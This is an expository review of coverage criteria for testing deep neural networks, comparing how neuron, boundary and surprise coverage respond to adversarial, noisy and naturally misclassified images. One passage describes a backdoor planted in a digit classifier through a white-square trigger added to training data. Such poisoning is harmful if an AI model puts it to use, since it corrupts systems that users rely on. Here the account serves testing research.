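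A rise in coverage guarantees nothing about errors, but the two could still be related in practice, since inputs with unusual activations may well be harder for the network. The usefulness of a rise as a signal depends on how often wrongly classified inputs raise coverage compared with correctly classified ones. Suppose a network gets 6 images in 100 wrong, and that 30% of the wrong ones raise coverage but only 10% of the right ones do. About 16% of the images that raise coverage are then errors. This is nearly three times the usual rate, which would be useful even though about five in six of those images would still be classified correctly. If both percentages were 10%, only 6% of the images that raise coverage would be errors, and a rise would be useless as a signal. The definitions of coverage do not determine either percentage, and both will tend to drop as the test set grows and fewer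 targets remain uncovered.

The size of the test set is also a confounder, as it is with ordinary code. If an engineer keeps adding random photographs, coverage and the number of errors found will both go up, even if coverage has nothing to do with errors.

### Saturation

Coverage measured against a finite list of targets can reach its maximum and stop rising. Once every neuron has passed the threshold, for example, neuron coverage stays at 100% whatever test inputs the engineer adds, even if they expose new errors.

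It may take more inputs to bring neuron coverage close to 100% than one much-repeated result suggests. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), Sun and colleagues showed that 25 random images of handwritten digits reach nearly full coverage while missing many of the network's mistakes. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) cites the same result as proof that neuron coverage is easy to achieve. But *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues, 2019) reports that when an image didn't activate a neuron, Sun and colleagues took the unusual step of sampling a value for it from between 0 and 0.1, which gave them complete coverage.

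If that description is right and the threshold was zero, nearly every neuron would have counted as active on the first image, and the other 24 would have been unnecessary. The result would come from how they treated inactive neurons, and would be poor evidence that 25 ordinary digits exercise a whole network. Sun and colleagues also make the looser claim that a few inputs from the training data can reach 100% coverage, which may well be true of small networks.

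Sekhon and Fleming's own measurements are more useful. Ten random digits, with a threshold of zero, gave an average neuron coverage of only 30.5% over LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, three small networks that recognise digits. LeNet-1 must have been below 100%, because the three figures add up to 91.5. But two specially generated inputs were enough to bring it to 100%, and the search went on to find many more inputs on which the networks disagreed. Sekhon and Fleming acknowledge that disagreement is an imperfect sign of a mistake, but LeNet-1's coverage could not have risen in response to any mistakes among those later inputs, because it was already at 100%.

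Yuan and colleagues provide a clearer case of saturation in BigGAN, a network that generates images. They gave it 32,000 random inputs spread evenly over ten classes of object, and neuron coverage reached 99.97% with a threshold of 0.25. When they kept only one class, a tenth of the inputs, coverage was still 99.95%, a difference of one or two neurons out of 6,403. With a threshold of 0.75, the figures were 86.66% and 76.90%. A stricter threshold can therefore reveal differences in coverage, but it doesn't make those differences a sign of errors.

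A longer list of targets also delays saturation. Sekhon and Fleming proposed counting combinations of active and inactive neurons in groups of three, two from one layer and one from the next. Their search produced 550 test inputs that brought neuron coverage to an average of 98.5% but covered only 31% of these combinations.

The extreme version of this approach, which Sun and colleagues call safety coverage, requires a test for every combination of active and inactive neurons in the whole network. A network with 300 hidden neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to test. Even a complete set of tests wouldn't guarantee correct answers. Tests 1 and 2 produce the same combination, with all four neurons active, yet the network calls one photograph a cat and the other a truck. A correct answer to test 1 therefore doesn't show that the answer to test 2 is correct.

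In software engineering, one criterion subsumes another if every test set that fully satisfies the first also fully satisfies the second. For example, sign-sign coverage subsumes neuron coverage at a threshold of zero. Kim and colleagues say there is no theoretical basis for guaranteeing that the subsuming criterion finds more faults, and no conclusive evidence that it does. They also expect most pairs of network criteria to be incomparable, with neither subsuming the other.

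### Continuous measures and their price

Saturation is a good reason to look for a measure with no fixed list of items to cover. Yuan and colleagues also object to dividing up activations and treating neurons as independent, and they point out that a neuron below the threshold can still affect the network's answer, unlike a line of code that never runs. These objections to the older criteria are sound, but by avoiding thresholds NLC loses all three properties that Kim and colleagues expect.

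In their example, two tests produce activations of +10 and −10 in a single neuron, giving a mean of zero and a variance of 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did and more. The added tests might even be the interesting ones, if they lie close to the boundary between two classes.

Yuan and colleagues' repair updates the figure only when it increases. With this repair, the engineer who starts with +10 and −10 gets 100, and the program discards the other two tests. An engineer who starts with +5 and −5 gets 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises this to 62.5. The score for the same four tests therefore depends on their order. The repair also doesn't fully restore monotonicity, because +10 and −10 alone score 100, more than all four tests do in the second order.

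To see how much this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues computed NLC for three image classifiers, shuffling each test set 20 times.

| Classifier | Largest drop on CIFAR-10 | Largest drop on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

Each figure is the gap between the highest and lowest of the 20 values, as a percentage of the highest. The usual variation was smaller. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation is about 1% of the mean for VGG16 and less for the other two. Still, an engineer who sees NLC differ by 5% between two ImageNet test sets can't rule out image order as the cause. Fixing the order would make the figure repeatable, but the choice of order would still be arbitrary.

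NLC also has no maximum. Yuan and colleagues suggest that testing is nearly complete when the variance stays level or tends to fall, but relying on this is risky. If all the tests so far lie at +10 and −10, as in the earlier example, an activation of 0 is completely new, yet it lowers the variance. Any number of tests in the unexplored middle would leave the repaired figure at 100, so testing would look complete. Yet Yuan and colleagues designed NLC partly to respond to activations in sparsely populated regions.

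### What the sum of covariances leaves out

A covariance matrix, the table of every neuron's variance and every pair's covariance, describes the shape of a cloud of activations. Kim and colleagues object that NLC loses this shape by adding up the matrix's entries. They give two matrices for three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In the first matrix, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3. In the second, only neurons 1 and 3 vary together, with a covariance of 2. The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so NLC is the same for both.

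A worse problem than lost detail is that NLC can fall when a test produces a new combination of outputs. The red-nosed clown that Pei and colleagues imagined is an example. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for noses and one for red, and each outputs 0 or 4. An ordinary face gives (4, 0) and a red car gives (0, 4). Both variances are 4 and the covariance is −4, so the layer contributes 4 to NLC. The clown gives (4, 4), which no earlier test produced. Adding it lowers the contribution to 2.67, because the two neurons are no longer perfectly opposed, and under the repair the program would discard the clown. Unlike neuron coverage, NLC takes the relationship between the neurons into account, but it counts a strong covariance as extra spread, so it doesn't rise for the clown.

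Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead. For two neurons, this is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance. In general, it grows with the volume that the activations fill. The determinant is 56 for their first matrix and 48 for their second. In the clown example, the face and the car lie on a single line, which has no area, so the determinant is 0. Adding the clown raises it to about 9.5, as one would want.

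Kim and colleagues admit that the determinant leaves NLC's fundamental problems in place. It has no maximum, and it can fall. In the clown example, running the face photograph a second time lowers it from 9.5 to 8. It also takes more computation than a sum, especially for large layers. The determinant is zero unless the tests outnumber the neurons in the layer, so an engineer with 1,000 tests and a layer of 2,000 neurons would learn nothing from it. A single neuron that never changes also keeps it at zero, however many tests are run. Kim and colleagues also considered the sum of the variances, which ignores covariances, and the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures spread in only one direction.

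A continuous measure can be monotonic and independent of order. One example, for a single neuron, is the distance between its lowest and highest activation. Activations of +10 and −10 give a distance of 20, which doesn't change if +5 and −5 are added, whatever the order. But this distance also doesn't reflect gaps between the two extremes. Kim and colleagues think that measures based on volume might work for whole layers, though they would be hard to compute and wouldn't give a percentage.

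Another weakness of NLC is that it adds up the layers' contributions, so a layer with large activations can dominate the total. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total for every network and dataset. ResNet50 has 54 layers by Yuan and colleagues' count, so the other 53 together contributed less than 11%. A rise in NLC is therefore mostly a rise in the spread of the last layer's activations.

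Later layers respond to more meaningful features, and researchers often choose a late layer on purpose, so one could defend this imbalance. But it can come from the scale of the activations, which may have no effect on the answers. In the four-neuron network, doubling the weights that feed A and B and halving the weights from them to C and D would leave every answer unchanged but raise the first layer's contribution to NLC on tests 1 and 2 from 1 to 4.

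Kim and colleagues recommend reporting coverage separately for each layer, as ordinary coverage tools do for files and functions. Some pairs of test sets then can't be ranked, because one may score higher in an early layer and the other in a late one.

### Coverage is not the power to reveal faults

Kim and colleagues also argue that a test set which finds more errors need not have higher coverage. In ordinary software, a single test that crashes the program usually covers much less code than a broad suite that finds nothing. Similarly, they argue, a test set made up entirely of edge cases may expose many errors in a network but have low coverage, because it leaves most of the network's normal behaviour untested.

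In the four-neuron network, if tests 1, 2 and 3 all have correct labels, together they find no errors, yet they reach 100% neuron coverage and 87.5% k-multisection coverage. The misclassified cat alone has an error rate of 100%, but reaches only 75% neuron coverage and 50% k-multisection coverage. An engineer who chose between the two test sets by coverage would pick the one that finds no errors. That might be reasonable for a broad check of the network, since a user also needs it to handle ordinary photographs, but it would be a bad way to look for errors.

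This counts against ranking finished test sets by coverage and expecting the ranking to match the errors they find, as Yuan and colleagues did in part of their evaluation. It counts less against the assumption behind coverage testing, which Harel-Canada and colleagues describe as implicit, that raising neuron coverage improves a test suite. That assumption concerns what to add to an existing set. The misclassified cat could have low coverage by itself and still add coverage to a set of ordinary photographs if it produced activations that they didn't. It didn't in the constructed case, but real misclassified inputs might do so more often than correctly classified ones.

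Kim and colleagues say that the ultimate purpose of a coverage criterion is to ensure that a test set can detect most of the faults that would otherwise emerge in use, and they recommend judging criteria by their response to real or deliberately introduced faults. On this view, breadth is a means of finding faults, and whether it works depends on where a particular network makes its mistakes. Seeking coverage should help to find mistakes that produce unusual activations. However, an engineer could raise coverage for a long time without getting any closer to mistakes whose activations resemble those of correctly labelled images, as the misclassified cat's do.

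## Experiments that add adversarial or unfamiliar inputs and measure coverage

The early evidence that coverage responds to errors came from adding adversarial images to an ordinary test set and checking whether coverage rose. Guo and colleagues count nine studies that add error-revealing inputs to a test set, including the papers that introduced boundary coverage and surprise coverage. Six others compare a set of ordinary inputs with a set of error-revealing ones. Only five keep the size of the test set fixed while increasing the share of error-revealing inputs.

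Adversarial images are convenient for these experiments because each one keeps the label of the original image. An altered image of a 7 is still labelled 7, for example, so a researcher can produce thousands of errors without having anyone label them. But adding these images also makes the test set bigger, and the attack may push activations to values that ordinary mistakes never produce.

### Adding attacked images to ordinary ones

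Ma and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on five networks when they introduced the DeepGauge criteria. Three were small LeNet digit classifiers with between 52 and 268 neurons, and the other two were the ImageNet classifiers VGG-19 and ResNet-50, with 16,168 and 94,059 neurons. For each network, they made an altered copy of every test image (10,000 digits or 5,000 photographs) and measured the coverage of the originals and copies together.

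The experiments used four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the network's error, and the basic iterative method (BIM) does the same in many smaller steps. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) alters fewer pixels, choosing those that raise the score of a particular wrong class. JSMA failed to run on the two large networks. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest alteration that changes the network's answer.

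| Test set | LeNet-4, k-multisection | LeNet-4, boundary | LeNet-4, strong activation | ResNet-50, k-multisection | ResNet-50, boundary | ResNet-50, strong activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 39.7% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| With FGSM copies | 49.7% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 29.3% | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| With BIM copies | 50.2% | 13.9% | 18.9% | 29.6% | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| With JSMA copies | 52.3% | 16.2% | 27.7% | – | – | – |
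| With CW copies | 50.1% | 10.5% | 13.5% | 29.4% | 4.7% | 5.4% |

The k-multisection figures are for 10,000 sections per neuron. Neuron coverage, by contrast, changed little between test sets, varying by less than one percentage point at every threshold on the two ImageNet networks. Ma and colleagues concluded that their own criteria, unlike neuron coverage, can distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones, and that higher coverage may therefore mean a better chance of finding defects. They also cautioned that, as in ordinary software, an increase in coverage doesn't necessarily reveal new defects.

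The k-multisection results only weakly support that conclusion. Adding the copies doubled the test set, and on ResNet-50 all three attacks brought coverage to within 0.3 points of the same figure, even though CW barely affected boundary coverage. This pattern would be expected if k-multisection coverage mostly reflected the extra images.

No comparison set added 10,000 more ordinary digits, but their effect on strong activation coverage can be estimated. A neuron is covered if a test digit activates it more strongly than every training digit did. If the 10,000 test digits and the 60,000 training digits come from the same source, a neuron's highest activation among all 70,000 has a one in seven chance of coming from a test digit. Ordinary test digits should therefore cover about 14% of neurons. The measured coverage was 13.5% for LeNet-4 and 14.9% for LeNet-5, but 38.5% for the tiny LeNet-1.

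By the same reasoning, 20,000 ordinary test digits should give about 25% coverage. Of the four attacks on LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, only JSMA on LeNet-4 exceeded that. Adding ordinary digits would probably have raised this coverage more than most of the attacks did.

The ImageNet results are more convincing. A second batch of ordinary photographs should on average add no more coverage than the first, since it repeats some of what the first covered. The first 5,000 photographs gave ResNet-50 a boundary coverage of 4.1%, so another 5,000 shouldn't raise it beyond about 8.2%, but adding BIM images raised it to 11.5%. On VGG-19, adding FGSM images raised it from 2.8% to 8.7%. The larger test set can't explain those rises, but it could easily explain the effect of CW, which raised coverage on VGG-19 to only 2.9%.

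### The same number of errors, very different coverage

Kim, Feldt and Yoo tested whether surprise coverage agrees with older criteria as a test set becomes more varied. They started with the 10,000 standard test images and added 1,000 adversarial images at each step, keeping the earlier ones, which shows which attack raised which criterion. Of the two versions of BIM, BIM-A stops once the network's answer changes, while BIM-B continues well past that point.

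These are the results for their CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Test set | Neuron | K-multisection | Boundary | Strong activation | Likelihood-based surprise | Distance-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 26.2% | 28.8% | 6.6% | 12.6% | 46.2% | 66.2% |
| FGSM added | 26.3% | 29.3% | 7.3% | 13.7% | 54.7% | 70.1% |
| BIM-A added | 26.3% | 29.5% | 7.3% | 13.8% | 55.8% | 70.6% |
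| BIM-B added | 26.3% | 34.1% | 24.0% | 47.1% | 57.7% | 80.9% |
| JSMA added | 26.3% | 34.3% | 24.0% | 47.2% | 61.1% | 83.4% |
| CW added | 27.0% | 34.4% | 24.8% | 47.7% | 63.2% | 84.1% |

Kim, Feldt and Yoo concluded that surprise coverage correlates with the other criteria except neuron coverage, which stayed level at most steps. Results for the digit classifier were similar. Its boundary coverage rose from 6.5% to 43.5% over the five steps and its likelihood-based surprise coverage from 29.5% to 62.0%, while its neuron coverage rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%.

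Set size does not explain the boundary results here. On the chance estimate, another 5,000 ordinary photographs would raise strong activation coverage on CIFAR-10 to about 23%, less than half the coverage reached with the adversarial images.

The number of errors doesn't explain the increases in coverage well either. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified every BIM-A and BIM-B image, so each batch added 1,000 errors. But BIM-A raised boundary coverage by 0.04 percentage points and BIM-B raised it by 16.7, about 400 times as much. The attacks differ in how far they continue after succeeding. Boundary coverage seems to reflect this difference, so an attack that stops early can cause just as many errors while barely raising coverage.

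The classifier was right about 82.27% of the original test images, so the test set already contained roughly 1,770 natural errors. The whole set covered only 6.6% of the boundary targets, so the natural errors can't have covered more than that. Adding a thousand BIM-B images increased coverage by two and a half times that amount.

Surprise coverage depended less on a single attack. FGSM added 8.5 points to the likelihood-based version on CIFAR-10, and BIM-B added 1.9. The size of each increase is only a rough guide to an attack's effect, because every batch fills some buckets and leaves fewer for the next.

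The results for DAVE-2, a driving network, are more favourable to coverage. Kim, Feldt and Yoo began with 5,614 road images and added three batches of 700 altered ones.

| Batch, in the order added | Mean squared steering error on the batch | Likelihood-based surprise coverage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.09 | 30% |
| One black rectangle | 0.42 | 42% |
| Several black rectangles | 0.10 | 42% |
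| Changed lighting | 0.38 | 76% |

Coverage rose a lot with the two batches on which the network steered badly and did not rise with the batch on which it steered about as well as on ordinary images, as should happen if coverage signals misbehaviour. But there are only three batches, and the images with several rectangles were added after similar images with one rectangle, which may already have filled the buckets that the later images would have reached.

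### Random noise and the variety of a test set

An adversarial attack both alters an image and makes the network fail. Random noise helps show how altering an image affects coverage when the change isn't designed to cause an error. Yuan and colleagues added random noise to 100 ordinary test photographs to make one set of 10,000 noisy copies and another of 100,000. They reasoned that the standard CIFAR-10 test set should have the highest coverage, because its 10,000 different photographs make it the most varied of the three, and that the larger noisy set should come second.

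NLC, the paper's own criterion, produced this order for three image classifiers on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most of the older criteria ranked the 100,000 noisy copies first. On a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, the ordinary photographs covered no boundary targets, the 10,000 noisy copies covered 1.75%, and the 100,000 covered 4.85%. Noise alone was therefore enough to raise boundary coverage. Some of the noisy copies may have caused errors, but the noise was small and random, and all the copies showed the same 100 scenes.

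Kim and colleagues dispute the assumed ranking. Two photographs that look alike to a person can produce quite different activations, so the noisy copies might also produce varied activations. To test this, they compared histograms of activations, averaged over each test set, for 20 retrained networks. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Noisy sets built from 100 random photographs had an average divergence of 0.00006 from the full test set. Sets built from 100 similar photographs in a single cluster had a divergence of 0.011, nearly 200 times as much.

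A sample of 100 random photographs can reproduce the network's average pattern of activity very well, but matching the average is a lenient test of variety. Such a small sample can still lack nearly all of the rare photographs in the full set, and those may be the ones the network gets wrong. Kim and colleagues' claim that the ranking depends on the chosen definition of diversity is better supported. Even if a criterion ranks test sets correctly by variety, that does not show that it responds to errors.

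### Alterations that leave the answer unchanged

Yuan and colleagues tested for errors separately. They attacked CIFAR-10 training photographs with CW and with projected gradient descent (PGD), a repeated small-step attack much like BIM, and more than 98% of the results fooled the networks. They chose training photographs because the networks had already seen their content, so any new coverage should come from the attack. They describe attacking the whole training set, which would make each adversarial set five times as large as the ordinary test set.

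For both attacks and all three networks, the adversarial sets had higher boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, distance-based surprise coverage and NLC than the ordinary set. They had lower neuron coverage and top-k coverage, even though they were larger. K-multisection coverage almost never increased beyond what the training data had covered.

They then ran a cleverer experiment. They picked 1,000 ordinary test photographs at random and applied CW or PGD alterations that left the network's answers as they were. Since these images cause no new errors, and the ordinary test set is ten times larger, Yuan and colleagues argue that a good criterion should score them above zero but below the ordinary set. The figures for ResNet50, again counting only coverage beyond the training data, were:

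| Test set | Boundary | Strong activation | Distance-based surprise (buckets) | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 0% | 0% | 146 | 1.0 |
| CW, answers changed | 3.9% | 2.7% | 336 | 2.4 |
| CW, answers unchanged | 3.3% | 2.3% | 0 | 0.13 |
| PGD, answers changed | 13.8% | 23.2% | 785 | 22.9 |
| PGD, answers unchanged | 0% | 0% | 463 | 0.20 |

With CW, boundary coverage was nearly as high for the 1,000 altered images that left the network's answers unchanged as for the far larger set that fooled it. The alteration itself must have produced this coverage, because the unaltered photographs belong to the ordinary test set, which had no boundary coverage. The same argument applies to distance-based surprise coverage with PGD, where the altered photographs filled 463 buckets and the unaltered ones could have filled at most 146.

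Yuan and colleagues conclude that these criteria respond to how much an image differs from the training data, not to whether it reveals a fault. Their results support this for boundary coverage under CW and for surprise coverage under PGD. But boundary coverage under PGD was 13.8% when the answers changed and zero when they didn't, which looks like a good signal of error. A difference in attack strength may explain this result. An attack that succeeds more than 98% of the time leaves few answers unchanged, so Yuan and colleagues presumably had to use a weaker version for the 1,000 images whose answers didn't change.

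NLC gave the expected order in all six combinations of network and attack, but this result is hard to interpret without the score of the same 1,000 photographs before alteration. As computed in these experiments, NLC can only rise as images are added, so the 1,000 photographs might have scored lower than a set of 10,000 even without alteration.

These results also need care because the images with unchanged answers include any that the network had already misclassified before the alteration. The networks were a little over 92% accurate, so there could be up to 80 such errors among the 1,000 images and up to 800 natural errors in the ordinary set. For ResNet50, the several hundred natural errors in the ordinary set did not push a single neuron past its limits, which is fairly strong evidence against boundary coverage as a signal of misbehaviour.

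Yuan and colleagues measured surprisingly low strong activation coverage for the ordinary test set on ResNet50. If chance decided which photograph activated each neuron most strongly, 10,000 test photographs and 50,000 training photographs should give a score of about 17%. Kim, Feldt and Yoo measured 12.6% on CIFAR-10 with a different network. The two teams may have recorded the training ranges differently. If the ordinary test set had scored about 12.6% on ResNet50, the CW images that left the network's answers unchanged would not have outscored it, although they would still have crossed limits that the unaltered photographs did not cross in Yuan and colleagues' measurements.

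### Harmless inputs as tests

Kim and colleagues reply that altered images can be valuable tests even if the network still gives the same answers. An attack moves an image towards the boundary between two classes. The present network may still classify the image correctly, but a later version, retrained on new data, might not. If coverage rises for such images, the criterion could therefore be working as intended.

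They supported this with an experiment on mutants, which are networks deliberately given the kinds of mistake developers make. Of 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 classifier, the ordinary test set exposed 44, and a set with adversarial alterations that preserved the original answers exposed 46.

The altered set exposed 46 mutants and the original set 44, a difference too small to show that the altered set is better. If the sets disagreed on only two mutants, and each disagreement was equally likely to favour either set, both would favour the same set half the time. If they disagreed on more, a gap of two would be even less remarkable. Kim and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it is better evidence that the alterations did little harm to the test set than that they improved it.

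This comparison also seems to differ from the one they are criticising. They describe altering the original test set, not a sample of 1,000 images from it. If the two sets were the same size, the result doesn't contradict a ranking that depended partly on the ordinary set being ten times larger.

Still, the reply usefully distinguishes between creating tests for the next version of a network and checking whether the current one misbehaves. Images close to the boundary may be useful for the first purpose, but the rise in coverage would mislead an engineer checking the current network, because its answers haven't changed. The mutant counts also don't include coverage, so they don't show whether the images that raised coverage were the ones that exposed mutants.

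Kim and colleagues recommend using nested test sets, where each contains the one before, rather than guessing which of two unrelated sets should score higher. The larger set exposes at least as many faults as the smaller, so researchers need not argue over how to rank them and can measure how much coverage rises from one to the next. But coverage may also rise just because the larger set has more inputs. A fair test would therefore also need a second sequence of sets that grows at the same rate with ordinary inputs, to show how much coverage rises without the extra faults.

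### Natural errors and unfamiliar photographs

We can't learn much about natural errors from any of these attacks. Wang and colleagues studied natural images, using 11 criteria, six datasets and nine networks. They examined separately whether a criterion helps to find in-distribution images that the network gets wrong and whether it helps to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images.

Four measures were useful for both: the likelihood-based and distance-based surprise scores, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage. All four compare activations with those seen in training. Wang and colleagues found that the two boundary measures were effective for detecting OOD images and required less computation than the surprise scores, although an unfamiliar image does not necessarily cause an error. Guo and colleagues, summarising the same study, say that criteria based on neuron outputs were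 less indicative of natural errors than surprise coverage. The two accounts are consistent if the boundary measures indicate natural errors better than the other neuron criteria do, but less well than surprise coverage.

This result is more encouraging than the attack experiments and closer to what an engineer needs. It is also compatible with the small boundary coverage of the 1,770 natural errors in the CIFAR-10 test set. Natural errors might cross a neuron's limits more often than correctly classified photographs do, which would help to rank them, and still cross very few limits compared with BIM-B images. The result is harder to reconcile with the zero boundary coverage that Yuan and colleagues report for ResNet50, where boundary coverage could not have ranked any natural error above any correct answer.

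Wang and colleagues also compared criteria on how well they track the diversity of a test set, and different ones did best. Criteria that follow paths of connected neurons through the network were highly correlated with diversity, more so than criteria that treat each neuron independently. Guo and colleagues conclude that it is hard for the earlier criteria to be sensitive to both errors and diversity. A criterion chosen because it tracks diversity may therefore be poor at detecting errors.

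## Correlation studies: coverage against errors, robustness and seeded faults

Correlation studies remove the effect of test-set size by building many sets of the same size and testing whether those with higher coverage contain more errors.

### Equal sizes and rank correlation

In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) show how much the size of a test set affects its coverage. They ran 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs through the ResNet-20 classifier and got a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5%. Without the second comparison, the rise from the attacked images would have looked like an effect of the attack.

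With equal-size sets, the usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. The researcher ranks the test sets by coverage, ranks them again by errors, and measures how well the two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a set's two ranks, n is the number of sets and there are no ties, then:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here is a made-up example with five test sets.

| Test set | Coverage | Errors | Coverage rank | Error rank |
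|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 61% | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 64% | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 65% | 30 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 70% | 22 | 5 | 4 |

Four of the sets have ranks that differ by one, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0. Kendall's τ, another common choice, is the share of pairs of sets that the two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Here the rankings agree on eight of the ten pairs, so τ is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6.

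Neither statistic depends on the size of the differences. If set 5 had a coverage of 99%, both would stay the same. A correlation can be statistically significant, meaning unlikely to arise by chance, and still be too weak to be useful. With 500 test sets, a correlation above about 0.09 or below about -0.09 is significant at the usual 5% level. Chen and colleagues call a correlation below 0.4 weak and one above 0.7 strong.

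### Mixtures of attacked and ordinary inputs

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues used nine combinations of network and dataset: six image classifiers, two driving networks and a speech recogniser. For each, they altered every test input with an attack suited to the task. They drew 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, with a random share of attacked inputs in each set, and correlated that share with seven kinds of coverage. The ranges below cover the attacks on each network, four for the image classifiers and two for the driving networks.

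| Network and data | Neuron | K-multisection | Strong activation | Likelihood-based surprise | Distance-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST digits | −0.14 to 0.13 | 0.14 to 0.58 | 0.26 to 0.56 | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.46 to 0.74 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.25 to 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.12 | −0.18 to 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | −0.36 to −0.25 | −0.62 to −0.33 | 0.06 to 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.71 | −0.40 to −0.21 |
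| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.39 to −0.06 | −0.09 to 0.34 | −0.25 to −0.16 | −0.74 to −0.69 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.20 to 0.34 | −0.11 to 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.19 | −0.20 to −0.01 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.26 to 0.01 | −0.24 to 0.24 | −0.08 to 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.01 |
| DAVE-2, driving | −0.86 to 0.19 | −0.43 to −0.03 | −0.65 to 0.53 | 0.96 to 0.99 | – |
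| Chauffeur, driving | −0.06 to 0.27 | −0.99 | 0.16 to 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.99 | – |
| DeepSpeech, spoken words | −0.79 | −0.51 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Likelihood-based surprise coverage tracked the share of attacked inputs on five of the nine networks. The criteria that count neurons did much worse. K-multisection coverage had a correlation of at least 0.4 in only one of the 29 combinations of network and attack, and a significant negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage was the best of these criteria, with five correlations of at least 0.4. Sign-sign coverage was too slow for the full study, but in a smaller test on VGG-16 with the CW attack its correlation was −0.54.

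Chen and colleagues explain the weak results by noting that attacked inputs are spread widely over the same regions of activation as ordinary ones. That would account for correlations near zero, but hardly for one of −0.99. On Chauffeur, attacked images may have pushed activations out of the training range, where k-multisection coverage has no sections. But top-3 coverage, which doesn't use training ranges, also fell, with a correlation of −0.98, so the altered images probably also activated a less varied set of neurons. The attacks on the driving networks blocked out parts of the image or changed its lighting, and both could easily make different road scenes look more alike.

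The good results for surprise coverage depend on its upper limit. Chen and colleagues set the limit at the highest score among the test inputs, on the advice of the criterion's inventors. When they lowered it so that the top tenth of scores fell outside, the correlation dropped from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08 for LeNet-5, and from at least 0.54 to −0.83 or lower for ResNet-20. They tried this on only four of the networks. If attacked inputs have the highest scores, a lower limit discards many of them and leaves fewer inputs to fill the buckets, which would explain the drop. The scores themselves may separate attacked inputs from ordinary ones as well as before.

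On VGG-16, many attacked images had higher surprise scores than ordinary photographs, but the scores were so close together that they filled only a few buckets, and coverage barely changed. An engineer could still have found those images by sorting them by score. On ResNet-50, the two kinds of image had similar scores, so sorting wouldn't have helped either.

Usman and colleagues also kept the size of the test set fixed, but replaced only 10 to 100 of its 1,000 ordinary digits with attacked ones. Coverage rose with the share of attacked digits for 10 of the 14 criteria and settings.

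They then did the same with poisoned inputs. To poison a network, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. Here the trigger was a white square in the corner of the image, added to 600 of the 60,000 training digits, and the network learned to answer "7" when it appeared. The network classified 98.6% of ordinary test digits correctly but only 10.4% of those with the square. As poisoned digits replaced ordinary ones, coverage rose in only five of the 14 settings and fell in four. The five were both versions of k-multisection coverage, one version of top-k coverage, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage.

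Usman and colleagues also counted how many inputs reached each target. In the sets with 100 poisoned digits, the most frequently crossed neuron limit was crossed by about 65 inputs on average, compared with at most one in the sets without them. The average across all limits was only 0.03 inputs. A few neurons had apparently learned to detect the white square. Boundary coverage counts each limit once, however many inputs cross it, so even a clear sign of the attack would raise it only slightly. Readers can't see this in the summary graphs, because Usman and colleagues rescaled each criterion's changes by its own range, which makes a tiny rise look as large as a big one.

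Another experiment by Usman and colleagues shows that coverage can rise without any more errors. They built sets of 800 ordinary digits from one, two, three, five, seven or all ten classes. The ten-class set had the highest coverage in 11 of the 14 settings, while accuracy stayed between 95.9% and 97.5% throughout. They consider this sensitivity to variety a strength in a criterion, which is reasonable if the aim is a broad test set. But for an engineer looking for errors, variety is another confounder, and keeping the sets the same size doesn't remove it.

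### Natural errors

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) was an early, preliminary study with two datasets. Chen and colleagues summarise it as suggesting that searching for adversarial inputs may do more to expose errors than structural coverage does. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) cite the study among those that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in natural test sets.

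Chen and colleagues looked for the same relationship in 500 sets of 1,000 ordinary inputs for each of their nine networks. Of 61 correlations between coverage and the share of errors, 45 were not significant, three were negative and 13 were positive but weak, with a maximum of 0.20. For likelihood-based surprise coverage on LeNet-5, the correlation had been 0.91 with attacked digits but was only 0.12 with natural ones.

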